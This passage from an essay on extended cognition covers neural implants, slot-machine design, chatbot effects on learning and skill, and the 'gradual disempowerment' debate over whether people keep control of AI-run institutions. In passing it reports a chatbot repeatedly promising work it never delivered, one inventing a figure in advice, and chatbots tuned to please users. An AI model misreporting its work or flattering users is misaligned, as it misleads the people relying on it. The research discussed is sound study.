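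The neurologist Mark Cook and his colleagues published the results in *The Lancet Neurology* in 2013. After a period of recording, the software worked well enough for the researchers to switch on the warnings for eleven of the fifteen patients. For those eleven, between 65 and 100 per cent of the seizures in the recordings fell within periods the software had classed as high-risk. But the group's clinical measures had not changed significantly after four months, so the trial did not show that such a device benefits patients in general.

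Leggett was certain that the implant had helped her. Jessica Hamzelou told her story in *MIT Technology Review* in 2023, drawing on interviews by the philosopher Frederic Gilbert. Leggett had had epilepsy since she was three. With the implant, she could take medication when it warned her of a seizure, and she began to go out more confidently than she ever had. She said that she and the device had become one. After about two years, NeuroVista ran out of money and she learned that the implant had to be removed. She and her husband offered to remortgage their house to buy it, but they could not keep it. She later said that she had not felt as safe since.

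The device gave Leggett control in the full sense, since it warned her of a process in her own brain early enough for her to act on it. She chose how to respond to the light, whether by taking a pill, sitting down or carrying on, and she did so in pursuit of her own aims. But she had no say over how long this control would last. That depended on investors in another country, who gained no power over her seizures when she lost her own.

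Leaving the implant in carried risks, because implants can become infected or break, and Doerr's missing scan shows what may happen to a patient when nobody is left who understands the device. An adult might still reasonably accept those risks to keep the warnings, as Leggett wanted to.

Gilbert and two co-authors asked whether removing such an implant could raise a human rights question. The implant is a better case for Clark and Chalmers's remark than a laptop, because surgeons had to open a woman's head to remove something she regarded as herself. Patients already have a right to refuse surgery, but that right would at most have let her keep the electrodes. Without somebody to keep the system running, she would have been in the same position as Campbell.

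### Tools that work for someone else

Second Sight and NeuroVista intended their devices to do what patients wanted. Around the time those companies were failing, several writers complained that philosophers of extended cognition had hardly considered tools that do something other than what their users want.

The philosopher Jan Slaby argued in 2016 that the field assumed a "user" who picks up "resources" for purposes he already has. He proposed studying "mind invasion" instead, in which an institution shapes how people feel and think until its demands seem like their own. His main example was office work. Suppose a woman joins a team whose members answer messages at eleven at night. Nobody tells her to do the same, but after a year she feels uneasy when her phone is off and takes this unease for dedication.

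Slaby's complaint is fair, but not every influence on a person's feelings is an invasion. Families, schools and friends also shape people's feelings without asking, often for the better. Something more must be wrong before we can say the office has invaded her mind, and a natural question is who gains from its influence.

In 2021 the psychologist Jesper Aagaard also accused the field of a "dogma of harmony". In its favourite examples, such as Otto's notebook and the blind man's cane, the tool always helps its user do what he intends. Aagaard had interviewed students who used laptops in class, and they described typing Facebook's address out of habit, without having decided to go there. They used the keyboard as fluently as the field's examples require, but it distracted them from the lesson.

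*Hostile Scaffolding* (Timms and Spurrett 2021, revised 2023) distinguishes benign from hostile outside support for thinking. Support is benign when it serves its user's interests. It is hostile when it depends on the same human ability to think with outside things, but undermines or exploits the user and serves someone else's interests. A compass that a wrecker has altered to bring ships onto the rocks is hostile, while a faulty compass is not, because nobody gains from the error. Stealing a compass also harms the sailor, but it is not hostile scaffolding because the harm doesn't come from the sailor's reliance on what the compass shows.

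In one version of the paper, Timms and Spurrett defend the idea by comparing extended minds with what biologists call the extended phenotype, the effects that an animal's genes have outside its body. One example is a beaver's dam, which benefits the beaver. But Richard Dawkins, who introduced the term, also applied it to parasites. A cuckoo chick's begging makes a reed warbler feed it, so the warbler's parental behaviour serves the cuckoo. If an organism's workings can extend into its surroundings, we should expect other organisms to make use of the connection.

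They also distinguish deep scaffolding, which takes over a significant part of someone's thinking, from support that does less. Otto trusts his notebook without question, so he would be an easy victim for anyone else who could write in it.

### Slot machines

One worked example of an extension turned against its users comes from *Addiction by Design* (2012), in which the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll described the gambling machines of Las Vegas and the people who play them. Timms (2023), in *Hostile Scaffolding (MA Dissertation)*, singles out two techniques from her account, virtual reel mapping and player tracking.

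An old slot machine had three mechanical reels, each with perhaps 22 places where it could stop. If one stop on each reel showed the jackpot symbol, the chance of three jackpot symbols was 1 in 22 × 22 × 22, or 1 in 10,648. Anyone could get a rough idea of the odds by watching the reels turn. In 1984 the engineer Inge Telnaes patented a machine in which a computer chip selects a number for each reel and stops the reel at the place assigned to that number. If each reel has 64 numbers and only one stands for the jackpot, the chance falls to 1 in 64 × 64 × 64, or 1 in 262,144, but the reels look the same. Telnaes wrote in the patent that it was important for players to perceive better odds than the machine gave.

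The designer can also decide how often the player seems to nearly win. If six of the 64 numbers stop the reel just above the jackpot and six just below it, the jackpot symbol appears next to the winning line on 12 of every 64 spins, almost one in five. If the reel stopped at all 22 places equally often, the symbol would appear there on one spin in eleven.

Like the navigators and the Tetris players, the player here uses a display to do some of her thinking, estimating her chances from what she sees. This method would work if the display reflected the machine's real odds, but the maker has designed it so that she gets the wrong answer.

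Casinos track players through loyalty cards. A player puts her card in a gambling machine to earn meals or free play, and the casino uses it to record how fast she plays, how much she bets and when she stops. Schüll described a system that estimated how much each player could lose before she would leave. When a player approached that point, an attendant might appear with a small gift, so the casino could influence her decision to leave before she made it.

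This gambler's difficulty is the reverse of Leggett's, since nobody can repossess anything from her. She brings her own money, can play for as long as she wants, and can press a button to cash out and leave at any moment. The casino controls the odds, how they appear to her, and when it gives her gifts, even though she seems to have more control than an Argus patient ever had.

The hardest question for the idea of hostile scaffolding is what counts as the user's interests. Some of Schüll's heavy players knew they would lose. They said they played to stay in the "machine zone", a state in which they stopped thinking about time, money and other people. If they wanted that state, the casino was selling them what they wanted. But many of them also wanted to stop and were trying to, so the machine seems to have satisfied one wish while working against another that they cared about more. This doesn't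 apply to a player who has thought it over and is content to spend her savings this way. Even she can object to the reels, though, because they gave her a false idea of what playing would cost when she made her choice.

The same analysis fits other products. Timms applies it to Twitter, where people who came to talk may end up talking in whatever way earns the most likes. Spurrett's *On Hostile and Oppressive Affective Technologies* begins with the cigarette, which manufacturers refined in ways that made taking nicotine more harmful. Spurrett, Colombetti and Sutton, in their *Introduction* (2025) to a collection of papers on the subject, still hold that artefacts contribute a great deal to people's thinking and feeling, and present the harms as a side of this that needs study.

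### What ownership, repair and exit can return

An obvious reply to all these cases is that users should have more rights over the tools they think with. Stronge's version is the broadest. He compares a phone contract to paying rent for part of one's mind, and argues that when memory and navigation run on private servers, a few firms own a stake in people's thinking. He wants public funding, open standards, cooperatives, and software that runs on the user's own machine. He expects a change of ownership to change who benefits, as Marx did with the looms.

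His proposals do not depend on the extended mind thesis. He cites public ownership of water, electricity and transport as precedents, and the case for a city taking over its waterworks required only that people needed water and had one supplier.

Ownership would have solved Leggett's first problem, since nobody could then have refused to sell her the implant. It did little for the Argus patients, who already had devices in their eyes, paid for by their insurers, but needed them repaired. A law could require implant makers to deposit their designs, software and safety data with an independent body, and to set aside money for support. Under such a law, a hospital could have checked whether Doerr could have his scan, and another firm could have made Perk a processor. This would have given patients back a good deal of control, but it wouldn't have guaranteed that anyone would do the repairs.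 With some 350 patients worldwide, a firm would have had little reason to learn the work unless somebody paid it to. No law could have made the electrodes in Campbell's eye repairable either.

Rights to own, leave or inspect a technology are least useful against hostile scaffolding. A smoker owns his cigarettes, but that doesn't protect him from them. A gambler already has the right to leave, but the machine affects her before she thinks of leaving. Public ownership doesn't guarantee protection either, since several Canadian provinces own gambling machines and depend on the income. A right to see how the reels work would help a player who wants to know the odds, but not one who is trying to stay absorbed in the game.

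Many casinos let gamblers put themselves on a list of people the staff must turn away. A gambler who signs it on a calm morning uses the self-control she has then to protect herself in the evening, when she will have less. The list works only if she signs it and the staff enforce it.

Norway removed all privately owned slot machines in 2007 and later replaced them with slower ones, run by a state company, that cut players off after they lost a fixed amount and made them take breaks. A 2009 study found that both gambling and gambling problems had fallen after the old machines were removed. The limits apply automatically to all players, including those who never had a gambling problem, and no player can choose to lift them.

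## What happens to people's own abilities when they think with AI, 2023–2026

The chatbots that spread after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 can take over part of almost anything people do with words, from solving a school equation to answering a lover's message, whereas an eye implant or a slot machine does one job. Chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next and can then write answers. Psychologists call handing a mental task to something outside the head "cognitive offloading", and they had long studied it in people who make lists or set reminders. Unlike a list, a chatbot can work out answers as well as store information.

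Studies of chatbot users often fail to distinguish what people can do without the tool from whether they direct the work when they have it. A manager who has dictated his letters to a secretary for ten years may have forgotten how to spell, but he keeps his power over the correspondence because he still decides what the letters say. A manager who spells perfectly but signs whatever his secretary puts in front of him has given up that power.

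### Clark on hybrid thinking

Andy Clark responded to the fear that AI will make people stupid in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025). He argued that humans naturally build thinking systems out of brains and other things, and that people should judge both the threats and the promises of AI with this in mind. The fear is at least as old as Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which an Egyptian king predicts that writing will make people forgetful. People who write probably carry fewer speeches in their heads, but they can compare two long arguments line by line, which hardly anyone could do from memory and which a test of recitation alone would miss.

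Clark's argument that people naturally build hybrids is a good answer to anyone who treats every lost skill as damage. But it doesn't show that a particular hybrid is good for the people who build it, and Clark didn't claim that it does. He advised people to get better at judging which AI systems to trust, and on which subjects. His optimism therefore depends on how well people can make that judgement, which experiments can test.

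Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, describe the view, which Clark opposes, that a calculator helps someone get the right answer without improving her mathematics, because it relieves her of the need to do any. They note that the extended mind thesis challenges this view, since if the calculator is part of her mind, her mind has done the calculation. They avoid the dispute by using the term "intellectual augmentation" for anything that improves people's mental performance, whether or not it changes the people themselves.

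### A chatbot in place of Otto's notebook

Otto consulted his notebook constantly, could reach it easily, automatically accepted what he read in it, and had accepted each entry in the past. A heavy user of a chatbot also consults it constantly, and she has easy access as long as she has a signal and the company keeps the service running. But she hasn't accepted most of what she reads in the past, because the chatbot composes its answers on the spot. She meets that condition only for things she once told the chatbot herself and that it has stored.

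Under the extended mind thesis, a tool is part of someone's mind only if she automatically accepts the information it provides. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that people should not accept a language model's answers automatically, and concludes that someone who uses a model well is consulting it rather than extending her mind. By the same test, a credulous user comes closer to having an extended mind than a careful one does, a difficulty that Otto's trust in his notebook also raised.

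The paper's preferred term for such systems is "AI extenders", which José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold introduced in 2019 for tools that extend what people can do without requiring them to accept the tool's output automatically. Unlike a notebook, an extender has abilities of its own and adapts to its user. The user may therefore lose the ability it extends, come to depend on it, or be manipulated through it.

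As *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) points out, Clark and Chalmers allowed that something may be part of a mind to some degree, or in one context and not in another. A chatbot that stores a man's diary might then be part of his memory when he asks about past events, but an outside adviser when he asks what to do next.

Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, asked whether a language model could itself have an extended mind. They connected one of OpenAI's models to 58 of Clark's publications, cut into passages. When somebody asks a question, another program finds the passages closest to it in meaning and adds them to the question before the model answers. They called the result Digital Andy and concluded that it did not qualify as an extended system. The question doesn't arise for Otto's notebook, which can do nothing until Otto opens it.

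### Suggestions that become part of an intention

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2025), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, think that tools that write need their own theory. They imagine a speaker at a conference who wants to criticize the philosopher Gilles Deleuze's writing but cannot find the right word. A colleague suggests "abstruse", and the speaker uses it to finish the sentence. They then ask what happens when a program that has learned the speaker's style from his emails and papers makes such suggestions all day.

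They call this midtended cognition because it lies between what a person intends from within and what an outside tool extends. They define it as including the program's contributions in the person's own intentional process of creating something. They describe such processes by their width and depth. Width is how much the process takes into account, from a single letter to everything relevant that anyone has written. Depth is how finely the person and the program take turns. A midtended writer receives suggestions in the middle of a thought, which is a finer exchange than the whole remarks of a conversation but coarser than the unnoticed signals between brain cells.

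Pérez-Verdugo had earlier used the example of a smart racket that adjusts a player's movements to improve her game. She may feel completely at one with it, even though it anticipates her strokes and alters them faster than she can notice. Her feeling is therefore no evidence that the racket responds only to her, although philosophers had taken this kind of smoothness as a sign that a tool was responding only to its user.

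The conference example is less troubling than the racket. The speaker already held the opinion and would presumably have turned down "shallow", so the colleague supplied a word without changing the intention. A harder case is a woman who starts a letter to her landlord meaning to demand a refund. A program keeps suggesting the next phrase, each one polite and reasonable, and she accepts ten of them. The finished letter asks the landlord to consider her concerns. She approved every phrase, but the aim changed without her deciding to change it. If she rereads the letter and remembers what she wanted, she can put the demand back.

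A chatbot's suggestions can also improve a person's aims. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* mentions students who reframe a problem or drop an earlier assumption after reading a chatbot's answer. Friends and books have always done this. As with Winner's reverse adaptation, it matters whether the person can still compare the new aim with the old one.

Noller (2025), in *4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction*, goes further than Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo. He argues that language models help constitute human agency as well as influencing it from outside. They depend on purposes that people set, he says, but also introduce new ones by filtering, ranking and generating what people see. He wants governments and designers to treat the models as parts of extended human agency, not as moral subjects in their own right. He also reports the objection that companies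 build many digital systems to serve interests that diverge from their users'. That objection is more serious for his theory than for its rivals. If a model is part of a user's agency and also serves its maker's purposes, the maker has influence inside that agency, where the user may be less likely to look for it.

Cuffari, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran (2026), in *Incorporating Machine-Others*, attribute agency to the human rather than the chatbot. As enactivists, they hold that thinking arises from a living being's active dealings with its surroundings and with others. On this view, chatbots adapt to their users but are not autonomous, because other people maintain them and even the measure of error used in their training comes from outside. Cuffari and colleagues argue that people nevertheless take chatbots into themselves, both by gaining skills from them, as they would from any tool,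 and by picking up their ways of talking.

Cuffari and colleagues worry mainly about a lack of friction, because they think people learn and develop partly through tensions with others. A friend who hears about the same problem for the eleventh time may get tired, start to worry, or suggest that the story has another side. A chatbot can keep the same tone indefinitely, and its user can set it to agree with her. Good friends do seem to help in this way, but some people's friction comes from a bullying husband or a bored doctor, and they may think more clearly without it.

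### Practising with a chatbot and sitting an exam without one

The best-known experiment on learning is reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2025). It involved nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes a randomised trial in about fifty classrooms, with four ninety-minute mathematics sessions in the ninth to eleventh grades. Some pupils practised with "GPT Base", a plain chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4. Others used "GPT Tutor", which ran the same model with teachers' input and instructions to give hints instead of answers. A control group practised without AI, and all the pupils then took an exam without it.

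During practice, pupils with GPT Base got grades 48 per cent higher than those of the control group, which had no AI, and pupils with GPT Tutor got grades 127 per cent higher. On the exam, the GPT Base pupils did 17 per cent worse than the control group, while the GPT Tutor pupils did about as well as it did. These percentages are relative, so a score 17 per cent below an average of 60 marks would be about 50.

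Bastani and colleagues concluded that pupils had used the plain chatbot as a crutch, asking it for solutions they would otherwise have had to find. The restricted tutor largely removed the harm, but KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* stresses that it didn't teach pupils more than ordinary practice did. Pupils who used the tutor got practice grades more than twice as high as those who practised without it, but did no better when working alone. In both chatbot groups, practice grades no longer showed how much pupils had learned.

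The trial is strong evidence about those lessons because it assigned the tools to classes at random. But it covered only one school and a small part of the year's mathematics, and GPT-4 often got the problems wrong. Later models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, so they are less likely to mislead pupils. But a pupil who copies a correct solution still hasn't practised finding it, so better models alone would probably not have removed the harm.

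In another study, help from the same company's chatbot improved learning. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 people worked on mathematics problems with help written by ChatGPT, help written by human tutors, or no help. Those with ChatGPT's help gained 17 per cent, compared with less than 2 per cent for those with none. They also gained more than those with human help, though that difference could have been due to chance. These results don't contradict the Turkish trial, because the control group here had no help, while the Turkish control group had its usual resources. They do show that people can still learn when they read help written by a language model.

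Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin found a similar pattern among adults in research at the AI company Anthropic. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (January 2026), they asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a software library that none of them knew, and randomly chose who could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without it. The AI group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference could have been due to chance.

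The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Within the AI group, people who had asked for explanations or asked conceptual questions did much better than people who had just had the assistant write the code. But the programmers chose these approaches themselves, so the higher scorers may have done better partly because they were keener to learn. The quiz also came straight after the task, so it didn't measure what a programmer would learn over months of using the library.

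Adhikari (2026), in *Doom Researching*, suggests why people may not notice that they are learning less. He separates a user's actual knowledge, *A*, from the knowledge she thinks she has, *P*. In his model, a fluent and reassuring answer raises *P* immediately, but *A* rises only when she works on the answer, for example by explaining it in her own words. *A* falls when she hands the AI work that would have built her understanding. The gap *P* − *A* therefore grows if she keeps asking and never stops to write anything herself. Adhikari started from his own experience of writing a thesis this way and has not measured the size of these effects. But his model fits the Turkish pupils, who did not think the plain chatbot had harmed their learning.

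### Doctors and Go players after the machine

People who already have a skill might lose it when they use AI. Most of the evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. Since about 2020, hospitals have been able to buy software that marks suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves.

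Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced such software at the end of 2021, comparing only examinations done without it in the three months before and the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before the change (28.4 per cent) and in 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4 per cent). The drop was six percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 1.6 to 10.5.

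The study compared an autumn with the following winter, so the season may explain some of the difference. It also didn't randomly assign doctors to work with or without the software, and the later patients may have been healthier or the doctors busier. The review found no other direct evidence of doctors losing skill in this way.

In June 2026 a Norwegian trial gave a different result. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed thirteen doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI software, while they used it, and after it was removed. The trial measured how often a doctor found at least one growth of five millimetres or more.

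| | Before | With software | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting level, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. The doctors had neither lost skill nor kept their gains. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about another study, by Okumura and colleagues, also calls that study's findings reassuring.

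The Polish and Norwegian results conflict less than they appear to. Both teams reported an odds ratio, where 1 means no change and a lower number means doctors found growths less often. The Polish estimate was 0.69 (interval 0.53 to 0.89), and the estimate for experienced Norwegian doctors was 0.93 (interval 0.76 to 1.12). Both intervals include 0.8, which would be a moderate loss. The teams counted different kinds of growth, so the ratios aren't strictly comparable, but the evidence so far is consistent with a modest decline without establishing one.

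The doctors decided where to point the camera and what to cut out, with or without the software, so none of this suggests that they lost control of their examinations. If the Polish doctors did get worse, they lost some skill but kept that control, like the manager who has forgotten how to spell.

Professional Go players got better after DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, in 2016. Players soon began to train with similar programs. In 2023, Minkyu Shin and colleagues reported using a superhuman program to grade 5.8 million moves that professionals had made since 1950. Move quality had changed little for decades, then rose after AlphaGo. Players also made more moves that nobody had played before in the same position, and these were better than earlier new moves. Clark cites the result as a sign that AI can make people more inventive.

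This is also a before-and-after comparison, but a rise after sixty flat years is harder to attribute to coincidence than a difference between neighbouring quarters. Some of the improvement may come from memorised openings, but tournament players compete without a program, so whatever they have learned is their own ability. They also train differently from the Turkish pupils. A player chooses a move, sees what the program would have done, and has to play the next game alone. Pupils with GPT Base could get an answer without first attempting one, and nothing made them try again by themselves before the exam.

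### Following the machine's answer

The experiments so far measured people without the tool. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, of the Wharton business school, studied how people direct their thinking while they have it. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (January 2026), they gave 1,372 people puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, five machines make five parts in five minutes, and people have to work out how long 100 machines take to make 100 parts. Many say 100 minutes, but the answer is five. Participants could consult a chatbot, which the experimenters had secretly set to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others.

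In a study by Shaw and Nave, people who could consult a chatbot did so on more than half the puzzles. When the chatbot was right, they did about 25 percentage points better than people without one, and when it was wrong, they did about 15 points worse. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an answer with little scrutiny. Participants who were paid for correct answers and told how they were doing rejected more of the chatbot's wrong answers, but not all of them.

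"Surrender" is a strong word for something that may be sensible. If a chatbot is right on a share *r* of the puzzles and people rely on it just as much whatever *r* is, then on average they gain

25*r* − 15(1 − *r*)

points, which is positive whenever *r* is above 0.375. A chatbot that is right nine times in ten would add 21 points. So the same habit can raise what people get right and leave them unable to tell when they are getting it wrong. On the definitions used here, their capacity goes up and their control goes down. Whether that is a good bargain depends on the cost of the tenth answer, which is nothing in a puzzle and might be a great deal in a prescription.

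Many of the things people ask chatbots about, unlike puzzles, have no correct answer. In *Who's in Charge?* (January 2026), Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic and three co-authors, one of them also at the company, examined about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They had AI, rather than people, read and sort the conversations, and looked for three dangers: users might come away with false beliefs, take moral judgements from the chatbot in place of their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values, for example by sending their partner an unedited message written by Claude.

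One study found a severe risk of users forming false beliefs in about one conversation in 1,300, of their adopting the chatbot's moral judgements in about one in 2,100, and of their acting against their own values in about one in 6,000. These rates are low, but a service with 13 million conversations a day would have about 10,000 with a severe risk of false beliefs. Risky conversations were more common on personal subjects such as relationships. Users also rated higher-risk conversations more favourably than others, so training a chatbot only to please its users might make the problem worse. Some users who had sent messages written by the chatbot came back and said that they regretted it, or that the words had not been theirs.

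These figures measure potential harm, because the researchers could rarely see what users did after closing the chat. They also don't show how often the same people would have taken bad advice from a friend. But the woman who sends a message she doesn't mean has lost something that no test of her writing would detect, since she may write as well as ever.

For *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), Beacock, Xu and colleagues followed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore between April and June 2025, using diaries, interviews and visits to homes and offices. Most felt that AI had given them more say over their lives. A flight attendant had learned to make music and become a DJ, and a father felt better able to judge the specialists treating his autistic son. People with unstable lives and little support tended to report the largest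 gains.

Mistakes rarely changed how these people used AI. A chatbot repeatedly promised a business owner, whom the researchers call Rhonda, a presentation for investors, but ten hours before the meeting it still had not produced one. She made it herself and kept using the chatbot, which she also credited with helping her leave a religious cult. A medical student called Sal sounded warier than he was in practice. After a chatbot made up a figure in some investment advice, he said, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place," but he had noticed the error only after a long exchange.

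Beacock and colleagues warn that feeling more capable may not mean having more power or lasting ability. They recruited people who already used chatbots every day, which excluded anyone who had tried them and given up, and several of the researchers work for Google, which sells chatbots. Still, some of the gains they describe are hard to dismiss as feelings. Rhonda, for example, wanted to leave the cult and did. Other participants were uneasy. Travis, who used AI for data analysis, had caught himself wanting to ask it for a simple sum, and made himself do it in his head. A woman in Singapore was pleased that her coworkers had noticed she spoke differently, though Cuffari and colleagues might question whether the new way of speaking was her own.

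### Whether unaided ability matters if the tool is part of the mind

If the extended mind thesis is true, it is odd to examine a pupil without her chatbot. Nobody judges Inga's memory by how well she would remember with part of her brain missing. Taking away Otto's notebook before asking him for the museum's address would show only that part of Otto can't find it. By this reasoning, the exam in Turkey tested only part of each pupil, and the practice grades measure more fairly what the pupils can do. A weaker memory or rusty arithmetic would be like the shorter guts that cooking has allowed people to have, a change in one part of a system that works better as a whole.

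This answer is consistent, but it applies to few of the people in these studies. The pupils had their chatbot for four lessons, and it gave them information they had never accepted before. The answer fits someone like Travis better, if he stops doing sums in his head. Even he would have reason for concern, because a company can withdraw or change the tool.

Another answer is that unaided ability matters even when the tool is part of the mind, because people use that ability to check the tool's output. Bastani and colleagues raise this concern, since AI makes mistakes that somebody has to catch. The plotter on Hutchins's ship could correct the bearings because he still knew what went into them. Shen and Tamkin's programmers were weakest at finding errors, which is a bad sign for this kind of checking.

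But people can sometimes check a task they can't do themselves. A pupil who can't solve an equation can still put the chatbot's answer into it and see whether the two sides match. A nurse who has used a dose calculator for years may no longer be able to do the calculation, but she will question a dose ten times too large as long as she remembers what patients usually get. If she forgets that too, she will give whatever dose the screen shows. So whether people keep the knowledge they need to check answers matters more than how much ability they lose overall.

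People can also ask a second program to check the first, and as the programs improve, this will often work better than checking by hand. A second program could have found the error in Sal's investment advice, but it could not have told the woman writing to her landlord that she had wanted a refund unless she had remembered to mention it.

Adults who hand AI a task they have already learned know roughly what they are giving up. A fourteen-year-old who copies solutions from a chatbot may never find out what it is like to solve the problem herself. GPT Tutor did not give the Turkish pupils the answers, so they could still find out. Their teachers and the researchers chose this restriction, and the pupils would probably have chosen the version without it.

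## Whether people can still steer institutions that run on AI, 2025–2026

The Turkish pupils practised with whichever chatbot their teachers and the researchers assigned them. Nobody has similar control over a country's companies and government departments. If these come to do most of their work with AI, people will have to correct them through existing means, such as strikes, purchases, votes and lawsuits. Researchers disagree about whether these would still work.

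### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argued that people could lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture without any AI system seizing power. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies and states serve people fairly well at present. This is partly because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting, and partly because they cannot run without people's work, spending and consent.
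2. AI could replace people in almost all of these roles.
3. Managers and officials would then have less reason to serve people, and votes and boycotts would lose much of their force.
4. As each institution drifted away from what people want, it would speed up the drift of the others.
5. People could therefore end up permanently unable to command resources or influence what happens.

In the United States, workers' pay has made up about 60 per cent of national income for over a century. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other work. Kulveit and colleagues think AI may compete with people in nearly all mental work, which would leave far less work for them to move to.

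Taxes show how the third step would work. Suppose a government raises 100 billion a year, 80 billion of it from taxes on wages. If it neglects its schools until wages fall by a tenth, it loses 8 billion. If automated firms come to pay 90 billion and wage-earners only 10 billion, the same neglect costs it 1 billion. The government then has much less financial reason to maintain its schools, though ministers may still care about them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which are funded by income such as oil revenue. Their rulers can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and need much less from everyone else.

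Governments also depend on the consent of the people who work for them. Harald Jäger could open a crossing in the Berlin Wall because the gates needed guards, and the guards could listen to him instead of waiting for orders. A government with automated gates would not need the guards' consent.

The state could replace lost wages by taxing the automated firms and paying everybody an income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this wouldn't solve the problem, because citizens who used to fund the state would now depend on its payments, giving officials power over them. The firms could also spend their profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. Any firm or country that kept people in charge might also fall behind rivals that didn't, which is the argument from competition in *Erewhon*.

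The loss could be relative, with people growing richer but directing a shrinking share of the economy. It could also be absolute, with people struggling to afford necessities because automated firms outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. If that is right, rising wages would not show that people are safe. The theory would also be hard to test early, because it is consistent with both rising and falling wages.

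The first step of the argument needs a qualification, because being needed gives people power only if they can withhold what others need. Plantation owners depended entirely on the work of enslaved people, who had almost no power because the owners used violence to stop them from leaving or refusing. The argument still holds with this qualification, since AI threatens to make refusing useless. If a company can replace its striking staff in an afternoon, the strike hurts only the strikers.

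The second step is the most uncertain. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while companies still needed people for a fifth of their work, those people could bring the companies to a halt.

### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI with electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform society, but call it normal because they think people can control it as they have controlled other technologies.

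They argue that the important question about AI is how much power it gives and to whom, not how intelligent it is. By power they mean the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have much the same brains as people 30,000 years ago but can do vastly more because they have better tools. AI is another such tool, so a more intelligent system doesn't automatically leave people behind. Under the definitions used here, however, the ability to change one's surroundings is capacity. The comparison with prehistoric people shows only that AI lets people do more, as a rented excavator does for its operator.

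Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's largest effects to take decades, which would give regulators, courts and insurers time to respond. This is their main argument that people can keep control. They distinguish new AI methods, the applications that companies build with them, and the adoption of those applications. A laboratory may find a better method for reading X-rays in a few months, but a company then has to turn it into a product that works in a hospital, and the hospital has to test it, train its staff and decide who is liable for mistakes.

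Narayanan and Kapoor also expect more and more of people's work to consist of controlling AI, just as factory workers now run and inspect machines that do much of what they once did by hand. People don't have to be smarter than the system to control it, because they can limit its access, audit its work and install automatic cut-offs.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that the cleverest party always wins, but a weaker one to Kulveit and colleagues, whose scenario is also gradual. Gradual damage can still end in collapse if nobody checks for it. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens objects that gradual effects would not show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies.

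*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets Narayanan as expecting AI to take over most of the decisions made by someone like Tim Cook, the longtime head of Apple. People moved to mental work when machines replaced physical labor, and the post asks what work they will move to next. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people will move to controlling AI. But a company will employ people to do this only if it has a reason to, and checking AI takes time and money.

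*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* rejects technological determinism, arguing that nobody can work out a technology's effects from the technology alone because they depend on how people use it. It mentions that chatbot companions surprised most observers, while the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not happened. This unpredictability counts against confident forecasts of disempowerment, but it also means that regulators may spend their time preparing for the wrong problem.

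### Crawford's optimism and the Mechanize essay

Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of progress, made a broader case for optimism in *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto*, published in instalments from 2024. He argued that technology has widened human choice and control. Examples are easy to find. In 1800 most people farmed where their parents had farmed, and many lost at least one child, while their descendants can choose among hundreds of occupations and vaccinate their children.

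Kulveit and colleagues accept that technology has usually made people better off, but they think it did so while economies and states still needed people. Nearly every technology that widened people's choices arrived when their work was needed, so we cannot tell from history whether the technology or the need for their work was responsible. Crawford's evidence is a good reason to reject Lewis's view that each gain over nature is a gain by some people over others, but it is less useful for judging a machine that can do most people's jobs.

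The founders of Mechanize, a San Francisco start-up, also welcome automation but deny that anyone is choosing it. Two of them came from Epoch AI, a research organisation that Fortune describes as a watchdog of the AI industry, and a third had left Epoch earlier. Tech Newsday's *San Francisco Firm Says It Out Loud* reports that the company aims to automate all work. Asked whether this was ethical, co-founder Matthew Barnett said that if society became much wealthier, the gain would outweigh the harm from job losses.

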